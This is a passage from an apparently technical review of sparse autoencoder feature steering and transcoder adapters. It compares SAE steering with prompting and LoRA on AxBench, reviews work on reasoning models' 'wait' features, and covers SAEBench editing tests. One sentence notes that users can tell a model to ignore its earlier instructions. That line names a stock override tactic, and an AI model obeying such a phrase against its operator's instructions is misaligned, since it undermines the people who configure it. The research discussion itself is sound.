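$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{target}}(x)$$

at every layer. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the same model on long reasoning transcripts. The adapter runs alongside each frozen base MLP, and the model adds the two outputs together.

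The rest of the model, including its attention blocks and token embeddings, comes from the target, so attaching the adapter doesn't turn a plain base model into a reasoning model. The right baseline is a hybrid with the target's attention and embeddings, the base model's MLPs, and no adapter. This hybrid hardly reasons. Its answers average about 1,200 tokens, and it solves 5% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

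Training used 50,000 reasoning transcripts and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hidden}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bridge}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert_2\, z_i^{\ell}$$

The first term keeps the final predictions close to the target's, and the second does the same for the activations after each layer. The bridging term penalises any change in the predictions when the first layers of one model are joined to the remaining layers of the other, in both directions. Without this term, the activations still looked accurate, but the predictions became much worse when Hu's group swapped some adapted layers for original ones. The last term is an L1 penalty on the feature values, weighted by the length of each decoder direction.

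The adapters need very few active features. Hu and colleagues trained five, which averaged 0.1 to 10 active features per token at each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders that replace a whole MLP. An adapter that averages 1.4 per layer has about 39 active features per token across all 28 layers. As with Ferrao and colleagues' adapter, the update on any one token is a low-rank linear map as long as the set of active features stays the same. The stored adapter is still large, with about 1.6 billion weights, more than a fifth of the model's total, because each layer has 8,192 features and activations of 3,584 numbers.

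Hu's group measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the target's:

| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without an adapter | 28.5% |
| Adapter with 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| Adapter with 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fully fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

The densest adapter thus achieved about 96% of the improvement from fine-tuning all the MLP weights on the same data. On three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Their answers were about as long as the target model's, from 4,000 tokens on the easiest mathematics test to 13,000 on AIME.

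The models with adapters got stuck repeating themselves more often than the target model, though. Hu's group cut off any answer in which one repeated phrase filled more than a quarter of a 200-token window. This stopped 0.2% of the target's answers, 3.3% with the densest of the five adapters and 8.3% with the adapter that averages 1.4 active features. On AIME, the rate for that sparser adapter was 17.7%. The hybrid without an adapter had the highest rate, at 31.6%.

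### Removing and adding hesitation features

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider. Hu and colleagues looked for the cause with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a chosen prediction. In their main example, the model had just given the correct answer to an AIME problem, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions came from features that directly promote words like "Wait", and these depended partly on features that respond to fixed formatting tokens in the prompt. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the answer and no features that checked it. In this case "Wait" looks more like a habit than a response to uncertainty about the answer, although the graph doesn't break down the computation inside the base model's MLPs.

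Hu's group then searched all 229,000 features and found 4,812 that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond mainly to a fixed position in the chat format. They removed features by setting their encoder and decoder weights to zero. Because they removed features in groups, the results don't show what any single feature does.

| Features present | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
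|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Full adapter without hesitation or format features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with format features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably makes the word rarer. Adding features is more informative, because adding both groups had several times the effect of adding either alone. Removing both groups also shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy did not fall on three of the four tests, but on AIME it fell from 26% to 20%. Changing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

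The same features can alter the original reasoning model. Removing a feature from the adapter is equivalent to adding a copy with its decoder direction reversed, so Hu's group attached reversed copies of the hesitation features to the original model. The copies made its text incoherent at full strength, but at half strength they shortened its answers and reduced accuracy slightly more than in the adapter experiment.

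GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 7,000 features as 48% general language, 37% technical content and only 8.6% reasoning. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that reasoning training mostly added domain knowledge. Feature counts are weak evidence for that. The transcripts were all mathematics, code and science, so many features would be active on technical content anyway, and 2.4% of the features controlled more than half of the answers' length.

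*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, another ICML 2026 paper, reproduces the same kind of difference with far fewer parts. Small SAEs trained on whole sentences of reasoning identify types of behaviour. A steering vector then induces each type in the base model, and a classifier determines when to apply it. Hu's graphs are partly consistent with this account, since the hesitation features seem to rely mainly on information the base model already computes.

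### What users can switch off, read and merge

| | SAILS | Steering-Conditioned LoRA | Transcoder adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user can switch off | The whole LoRA | Individual specialists | Individual features |
| What a user can read | The features that supplied the starting directions | The features that route each token | What activates each feature and which tokens it promotes |
| SAE needed at run time | No | Yes, the encoder | No, but the adapter runs at every layer |
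| Do the original directions keep their meaning? | Only partly | The SAE is frozen, but its input may change | There are none, since training creates the features |

Only the SAILS adapter can be merged into the model's weights, because the other two are nonlinear. In principle, one could also delete a column of its $B$, but each column mixes so many features that the effect would be hard to interpret.

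Training also moves the columns. Wang and colleagues compared the space the columns span before and after training, and found average angles of 41° for Gemma-2-2B, 44° for Llama-3.1-8B and 54° for Gemma-2-9B. A direction at 54° to the original space has only about a third of its squared length inside it. The SAE labels therefore describe the adapter's starting point better than what it does after training. An optional penalty kept the angles between 10° and 13°, and on the 2B model it lowered the safety rate from 96.8% to 95.2%. As written, this penalty applies to everything in the activation outside the safety directions, including information the model needs for other purposes, so a strong penalty could do a lot of damage.

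Freezing an SAE keeps its directions fixed, but its input activations can still change. If Steering-Conditioned LoRA changes a layer before the SAE, the SAE encodes activations unlike those it was trained on, and its feature labels may become less accurate. The labels for transcoder adapters come from the finished adapter, so they can't become inaccurate in this way. Hu's group also recomputed each feature's activity from the hidden states of the original base and reasoning models. The recomputed activity matched the adapter's own activity much more closely with the reasoning model's hidden states than with the base model's.

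## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering vectors

To make a model keep mentioning baseball, someone can ask for it in the prompt, train a LoRA on texts about baseball, or compute a dense steering vector, which is a direction taken from the activations without an SAE. Finding and tuning an SAE feature takes more work than writing a prompt, so it needs some advantage to be worth using. *AxBench* (ICML 2025) compared these methods on the same task, and SAE features ranked near the bottom. Later studies have narrowed the gap, and in a few cases steering with SAE features beats a prompt.

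### How AxBench scores an answer

The benchmark uses two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, the 2B at layers 10 and 20 and the 9B at layers 20 and 31. Each of these layers has its own list of 500 concepts, taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Google's public SAEs. This choice of concepts ought to favour SAEs.

The main methods are:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the user's request.
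- **LoRA and full fine-tuning.** Both train on example answers that contain the concept.
- **ReFT-r1.** This method, which *AxBench* introduced, trains a single direction so that adding it to the activations makes the model write about the concept.
- **Difference-in-means.** The steering vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- **SAE.** The program adds the decoder direction of the feature whose label is the concept.

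The requests are ordinary ones from AlpacaEval that have nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer the three ratings that Louapre also used, from 0 to 2, for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

or zero if any rating is zero.

With the harmonic mean, a method can't make up for unreadable text by mentioning the concept more often. If a user asks for a cake recipe and a model steered towards baseball writes "Flour baseball baseball two eggs inning baseball", the judge might give it 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 0 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1, half the maximum, but the harmonic mean is 0. If the text were clumsy but readable, with a fluency rating of 1, the harmonic mean would be 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

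*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two real examples from Gemma-2-9B. With a China feature turned up, the model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. This answer was rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 0. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer was rated 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

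### Where SAE features ranked

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
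| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

The maximum score is 2, and every nonzero score is at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers failed completely on one or more of concept, instruction and fluency.

ReFT-r1 also adds only one vector, yet it nearly matches LoRA at layer 10 of the 2B model, so the gap can't be due to a weakness of adding one vector. Unlike an SAE, whose directions come from reconstructing activations, ReFT-r1 trains its direction on the model's output.

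Prompting also gained the most from a larger model, with its average rising from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model. The SAE's average stayed at about 0.165, and LoRA's fell slightly. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, but these results give no reason to expect SAE steering to catch up as models grow.

### Detection results, including Google DeepMind's

*AxBench* also tests how well each method distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The measure is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference-in-means averaged 0.942 and the labelled SAE features averaged 0.695. Using the labelled examples to select the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the SAE average to 0.917.

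Google DeepMind's interpretability team published another negative result in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Its main experiment was also about detection. The team trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, and those that read SAE features did worse than simple linear ones that read the raw activations, especially on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Nobody edited a feature in the main experiment, so it isn't evidence for or against steering with SAEs, although people often cite it alongside *AxBench* as a reason to give up on them.

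### Objections to the AxBench result

One complaint is that the feature labels are bad, and *AxBench* itself warns that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions may be inaccurate. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to scores and statistics, steering with it fails because of the label, not the SAE. The prompt and the LoRA aren't affected because they work from the label's wording.

The bottom row of the table gives a partial answer. Choosing the feature by how well it detects the concept removes the dependence on Neuronpedia, and it fixed most of the SAE's detection problem. But the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157, so better labels for what activates a feature were not enough to improve steering. This fits the earlier distinction between features that detect a concept and features that produce it.

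A stronger criticism of *AxBench* is that it doesn't check whether a feature has any effect before steering with it. Arad and colleagues made steering two to three times as effective by filtering features on their output scores. Multiplying the SAE score of 0.165 on *AxBench* by two or three gives roughly 0.33 to 0.5, which would put SAEs clearly ahead of difference-in-means but still behind LoRA.

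*AxBench* also edits only one feature at a time, although an SAE may have split the concept among several. It is unclear how much this matters, because in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, steering with eight features together worked barely better than steering with one.

The comparison is also uneven because LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means learn from texts sorted by concept, while the labelled SAE feature does not. This gives SAEs little advantage, since a language model can write such texts in minutes. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. That's true, but this training is also why a user would try a prompt first.

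### A reply with features labelled from datasets

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the complaint about labels in May 2026. They labelled features by matching them to tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, rather than asking a language model what each feature means. A post about Major League Baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The feature "predicts" a tag if this share is above a threshold, and they try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best. The match between a feature and a tag is

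$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts with the tag that the feature correctly predicts, $FP$ the number it predicts wrongly, and $FN$ the number it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that they set to 0.001. With $w$ = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score.

For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10. Suppose 100 posts have the tag, and a feature finds 60 of them, misses 40 and wrongly picks 5 others. The ordinary F1 score is 120/165, or 0.73, and the weighted version is about 120/210, or 0.57.

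Penalising false positives heavily raises the threshold, so the feature has to be active through much of a post to count. The match is then based on posts that are mainly about the topic, which helps because people often leave out tags for topics that a post only touches on.

They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum. They then steer Gemma-2-9B by clamping one feature at a time, with the reconstruction error added back, and score 20 answers per pair at each steering strength using *AxBench*'s scoring method.

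With these labels, the features from several forums scored about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA. The results appear as charts without exact figures, but LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model, which would put the features at roughly 0.6, three or four times the SAE scores in *AxBench*. That would be far above difference-in-means, and above ReFT-r1 at layer 31 but not at layer 20, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. Prompting still scored higher than the features.

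The improvement doesn't seem to come from tuning to one layer. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the method at layer 32 with seven of the forums, then applied it unchanged to layer 17 and to four new forums, with mostly similar results. They also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to the original *AxBench* ones, so the original result still describes the average labelled feature.

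On the concept rating alone, SAE steering scored almost as high as prompting. Its overall shortfall must come mostly from the other two ratings, so the steered model writes about the right thing but writes worse or neglects the request. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Jørgensen and Hansen's match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds, because they didn't train a LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They took its score from *AxBench*, where the concepts are wordier and often obscure. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, which they attribute to simpler wording, and a LoRA would probably have improved for the same reason. The LoRA they compared against also seems to have been weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports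 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA on 500 *AxBench* concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in *AxBench*, and 0.867 for a simpler "shift adapter". It doesn't test an SAE in that comparison.

The two studies also choose concepts differently. *AxBench* starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with thousands of possible concept-feature pairs and keep the 50 that match best. Their result shows that a wide SAE contains a fair number of features that steer well, and that tagged data can be used to find them. It doesn't show that the SAE has such a feature for every concept a user might want. I expect this partly explains why choosing features by detection didn't improve steering in *AxBench* but worked for Jørgensen and Hansen even when they left out the output score, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

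Labels did not fully account for the method's results. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features their method had selected but went back to the Neuronpedia labels, steering still worked better than with random features. The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a public set of SAEs, and they don't explain why.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores depend on a language model's judgement of the text, and Jørgensen and Hansen found some strange ones. A model steered with a "training" feature drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth, but scored 0 for the concept. With a "spain" feature, it wrote a code comment in Spanish, and with a "cavalry" feature, it changed "the chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a horse. Both of these answers also scored 0.

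The examples show that the score measures whether a feature matches the exact wording of its label. The judge's decisions are defensible, since a horse isn't cavalry and a Spanish comment doesn't mention Spain, but a feature with a real and consistent effect can score zero if its label is slightly off. This lowers scores for SAE steering more than for prompting, because a prompt contains the label itself.

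A small group of Danish undergraduates also rated some answers. They tended to be more generous than the GPT-4o-mini judge on some ratings. There was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

### Features against activation differences

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, uses tests with right answers instead of a judge. The dense vector is the average activation on prompts with an instruction or worked examples, minus the average on the same prompts without them. To choose an SAE feature, Xie lists the most active features at the last token of each prompt, with and without the instruction, and removes those in both lists, which gets rid of features that are active on almost any prompt.

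A constant strength caused trouble on mathematics problems, where the model would write "Since Since Since". Xie therefore lowers the strength with every generated token:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha \left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens generated so far, $\alpha$ is the starting strength, and $\omega$ and $k$ set how quickly the strength falls. With $\alpha$ = 400, $\omega$ = 0.5 and $k$ = 3, the strength is 400 on the first token, 119 on the second, 50 on the third and 3 on the ninth. The program also rescales the steered activation to its original length, so a large $\alpha$ changes only its direction.

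The mathematics tests used the base Gemma-2 models. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the last number in the answer was correct. The word problems in SVAMP are shorter and easier than those in GSM8K.

| | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.76 | 39.60 | 22.29 | 64.70 |
| Activation difference | 12.13 | 40.30 | 53.37 | 54.50 |
| Starting word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 15.09 | 38.90 | 53.90 | 55.60 |
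| One SAE feature | 16.83 | 42.20 | 49.13 | 68.60 |
| Starting word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 16.38 | 42.70 | 48.67 | 67.50 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.22 | 48.30 | 69.60 | 80.60 |

Across four datasets and two models, the SAE feature beat the activation difference in seven of eight comparisons, all but GSM8K on the 9B model. The activation difference often performed worse than no steering, as it did on SVAMP with the larger model. The size of the SAE's lead is somewhat uncertain, because Xie's best results on GSM8K and SVAMP with the 9B model come from different values of $k$.

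Xie found that steering with the activation difference nearly always made the 2B model begin with "If" and the 9B model with "First", and that putting that word at the start of the answer gave similar accuracy. Steering with SAE features gave accuracy within about one percentage point of starting the answer with "Since" or "to" in all eight comparisons. Because the steering strength mostly fades after a few tokens, the most likely explanation is that steering chose a good opening word and the model wrote the rest of the answer unaided. If so, calling the feature a "reasoning" feature overstates what it does, and prompting with one word works about as well. Eight worked examples gave much higher accuracy than any of these methods.

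### Steering in place of a formatting instruction

Xie tested instruction following on tasks from IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in lowercase. Xie left the requirement out of the prompt and tried to make the instruction-tuned 9B model meet it through steering alone, this time at constant strength.

| | JSON | Lowercase | Uppercase |
|---|---|---|---|
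| Instruction in the prompt | – | 80.00% | 70.11% |
| Activation difference | 97.56% | 95.56% | 65.52% |
| Best single SAE feature | 43.90% | 92.22% | 81.61% |

Without steering or an instruction, the model never wrote entirely in lowercase or uppercase. Both steering methods beat an explicit instruction at producing lowercase text, but only the SAE feature did so for uppercase. The percentages are consistent with tests of about 90 prompts, so the SAE feature's lead over the instruction in uppercase would be roughly ten answers.

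The SAE did worse than prompting on JSON, a format for structured data. Three features with labels related to JSON scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%, while adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt scored 67.1%. The feature that worked for uppercase has a label about rules and conditions in user agreements. The connection makes sense in hindsight because legal documents use a lot of capitals, but searching the labels for "uppercase" would not have found the feature.

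The two methods mostly performed similarly on requests to answer in one of ten languages. SAE steering failed when the instruction was to include a particular word, because the most active features were nearly the same with and without the instruction. A model has to represent "include this word" for any word in the vocabulary, and a single fixed direction can't specify which one.

### A case where many features beat a prompt

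Morise reports the most favourable comparison for SAEs in the second half of 2026. The method steers a model towards seven kinds of question about a topic, using many features instead of one. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, Morise fixed the number of features at 100 and compared the results with a prompt that asks for the intended kind of question. The scores are the share of 200 topics on which the judge recognised that kind.

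| Kind of question | Prompt | SAE steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.975 | 0.800 |
| Causes and background | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Scope | 0.255 | 0.925 |
| Consequences | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Implementation | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Evidence and examples | 0.910 | 0.995 |
| Alternatives | 0.910 | 0.940 |

Steering scored higher than the prompt on five of the seven kinds of question, and all the answers in the table averaged at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and format. Steering averaged 0.95 overall and the prompt 0.82, but three quarters of that gap comes from questions about scope, where the prompt worked one time in four. That looks more like a badly worded prompt than a limit of prompting, and someone who noticed the problem would presumably rewrite it.

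Steering also had advantages that the prompt lacked. For each kind of question, Morise reports the best result from 17 steering strengths and two settings of another parameter, without using a separate set of topics to choose these values. The steering vectors were made from at least 10,000 example questions per kind, filtered by Qwen3.6-27B, which also judged the results. The vectors were therefore based on examples of what the judge counts as, for instance, a question about scope, while the prompt contained only a description.

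On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt did relatively well on criteria and causes, and steering was better on the other kinds. Even with the caveats, these results differ from those in *AxBench*, where SAE steering scored less than a fifth as high as the prompt. Much of the difference probably comes from using many features and thousands of examples.

### Overridden prompts, dispositions and larger models

None of these comparisons tested prompting or feature edits against a user who was trying to undo them. *AxBench* puts the concept instruction before a harmless request, and nothing later in the conversation contradicts it. In real use, someone can tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a model may drift away from them in a long conversation. A feature edit acts on the activations whatever the user types, so it might be more robust than a prompt, but its effect also varies with the prompt,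 as Louapre found with the Eiffel Tower.

Most of the targets are topics. A judge can see in a single answer whether a model has mentioned dinosaurs, and crudely pushing the model towards dinosaur words achieves much of the effect. A disposition, such as admitting uncertainty or refusing to flatter, shows only in how a model responds across many situations, and sometimes the right response is to do nothing unusual. Morise's kinds of question are closer to dispositions, since each can apply to any topic. The preference training by Ferrao and colleagues is closer still, but the model's writing deteriorated badly even though the adapter met its objective.

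The models are also small, with 2 to 9 billion weights. Larger models follow instructions better, so steering would have to work better to match prompting. They may also have cleaner features, which would help steering. Anthropic's demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet don't show which effect is bigger because they didn't include a comparison with prompting.

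## Whether top-K and the sparsity level affect steering

*AxBench* steered with Google's JumpReLU SAEs, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, so their scores don't show how well a top-K SAE would have done. Top-K SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity, but this doesn't necessarily make them better for steering. Steering by adding a feature's decoder direction to an activation doesn't use the reconstruction, so a more accurate SAE helps only if its training also produced better directions.

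### Ninety SAEs, two scores each

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 features each, 30 for each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. (This is not the Wang group that developed SAILS.) They used five designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, top-K, BatchTopK and Gated, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. They trained each design at six sparsity levels, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

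For the interpretability score, a language model reads 15 passages on which a feature is active, writes a description, and predicts which of 14 new passages activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so if the feature is inactive on all ten, always answering "inactive" would score 0.71. For the steering score, the group applied *AxBench*'s method to 100 random features per SAE and used the same descriptions as target concepts.

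To compare the two scores, they took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Leaving ties aside, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, so the two scores ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.39 among top-K SAEs, 0.42 among JumpReLU SAEs, 0.32 among BatchTopK SAEs and −0.20 among Gated SAEs. The correlation also varied with sparsity. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were unrelated.

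| Active features per token | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

This table shows only that, among SAEs with about 50 active features, the more interpretable ones tended to steer better. It isn't evidence that sparser SAEs steer better. An SAE with 820 active features might steer just as well, but its interpretability score wouldn't help predict how well it steers.

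Even the overall figure is rough. A vague description, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", can lower both scores, which would create a correlation even if interpretable features had no special effect on the output. Each row of the table also pools SAEs from three models, so differences between the models can contribute to the correlation. (Within a single model, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.46.) Random variation would instead hide part of any real relationship, because so few answers were usable. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs averaged 0.142 out of 2 for steering, and since every nonzero score is at least 1, a typical SAE had at most 71 usable answers out of 500.

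### After filtering the features

Wang's group suspected that ineffective features were obscuring the pattern, so they filtered them by a measure they call Δ Token Confidence. The model reads the words "From my experience," with and without the feature amplified by a factor of 10. The measure compares the probability of the likeliest next token in the two runs:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\max} - \log p'_{\max}$$

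where $p_{\max}$ comes from the run without the edit and $p'_{\max}$ from the run with it. If the edit raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.5, $\Delta C$ is −0.92. The filter keeps features with a large change in either direction. It therefore finds features that strongly affect the output, without checking what they make the model write about.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
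|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Filtered by Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Filtered by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table give only 41%, 37% and 13%. The procedure also favours their filter. They tried sets ranging from a single feature to a fifth of the features, and kept whichever set steered best for each SAE. With one feature, the score depends on five answers, so picking the best of many small sets would raise it even if the filter were useless. The output-score sets were the same size, but their filter still has an advantage if that size was the one that suited it.

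The paper reports that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after filtering, with a correlation of −0.07. However, this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage gain from filtering, not the filtered steering score. Suppose filtering raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4. The second SAE still steers better after filtering, but its gain is 100% instead of 200%. The correlation can therefore be zero or negative even if more interpretable SAEs still steer better.

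No SAE design was consistently best. BatchTopK had the largest and steadiest gains, and top-K's were more mixed, but these gains are percentages of each SAE's own starting score. Even the older output-score filter raised the average steering score by 71–80%, which suggests that someone with a top-K SAE should work on choosing features before considering a different SAE.

### Steering with very sparse and less sparse SAEs

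In their main experiments, Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had 131,072 features, of which only 10 or 11 were active on an average token. When they repeated the experiments with less sparse SAEs for the same layers, steering worked about as well, judging by their charts.

Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a contrast with Wang's findings, but the two results are compatible. Wang's group measured how well interpretability predicts steering, not whether sparse SAEs steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered only with their best-matching features, so their result shows that both kinds of SAE contain good features for steering, though one kind could still contain many more.

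The adapters that Ferrao and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B provide weaker evidence for the same view. The earlier and final versions reached almost the same preference loss, although the earlier one used an SAE with an average of 21 active features and the final one used an SAE with an average of 73. The two adapters also differed in other ways, which could have offset a real effect of sparsity.

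### SAEBench's editing tests

Strengthening a concept in generated text is a fairly forgiving task. Removing a concept, or changing one fact and leaving related facts alone, puts more demands on how an SAE divides concepts among its features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Four of the tests edit features:

- **RAVEL** copies some feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.
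- **Unlearning** clamps features for hazardous biology to negative values wherever they are active, and checks that the model can still answer questions on other subjects.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that should identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. It sets a few gender features to zero, usually 20, and measures how much the classifier improves.
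- **Targeted probe perturbation** sets the features for one category, such as dentists, to zero. It measures the damage to the classifier for that category, minus the average damage to classifiers for other categories.

The score for spurious correlation removal is

$$\frac{A_{\mathrm{edited}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{ideal}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy, and the ideal classifier trained directly on professions. If the edit raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the ideal is 90%, the score is 0.5. Both this test and targeted probe perturbation run classifiers on edited activations, so neither shows what the language model would write.

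When SAE reconstructions replaced activations in Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best with fewer than 100 active features. Top-K came second, followed by JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (a ReLU SAE with a modified sparsity penalty) and ordinary ReLU. Most of these differences became small between 100 and 500 active features.

This ranking holds only partly for editing. ReLU, the worst at reconstruction, also did worse than every other design on RAVEL and both classifier tests, though it was comparable on unlearning. But the Matryoshka SAE, only fifth for reconstruction, had the best scores on RAVEL and both classifier tests in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. This is broader evidence for Matryoshka training than the earlier first-letter results. However, the Matryoshka SAE didn't lead on spurious correlation removal on the much smaller Pythia-160M,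 and it often had no lead above 200 active features.

The Matryoshka SAE in these tests selects features with the BatchTopK rule, as the top-ranked BatchTopK SAE does, but it is trained with a nested loss. The nested loss made reconstruction slightly worse and editing better. The training loss therefore seems to matter more for precise edits than the choice between top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

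When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved, but most autoencoder designs got worse at spurious correlation removal. They think feature splitting is a likely cause, because an edit to a few features then misses more of the concept. Editing more features didn't eliminate the problem.

The best sparsity level depended on the test. Feature descriptions were most accurate at low L0 (few active features), while spurious correlation removal sometimes worked best at moderate L0. Results on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were unexpectedly better at an L0 above 400. Karvonen's group recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

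Targeted probe perturbation deserves less weight than the other tests. Top-K SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher on it than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy, so the comparison may mislead. The result still casts some doubt on a test meant to reward well-separated concepts.

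### How K could change the directions

A small example shows why K might be too low or too high. Suppose French text has the direction (1, 0) and legal language has the direction (0, 1). Some tokens express one concept, while tokens in a French contract express both and have the activation (1, 1).

With K = 1, an SAE with separate French and legal features has to drop one of them on the contract, which leaves a squared error of 1. A merged feature along (0.71, 0.71) would remove this error, so learning one can reduce the training loss. Steering with the merged feature at strength 4 then adds about 2.8 units each of French and legal language. If the SAE doesn't learn a merged feature, the dropped concept stays in the reconstruction error, where an edit to the code can't remove it.

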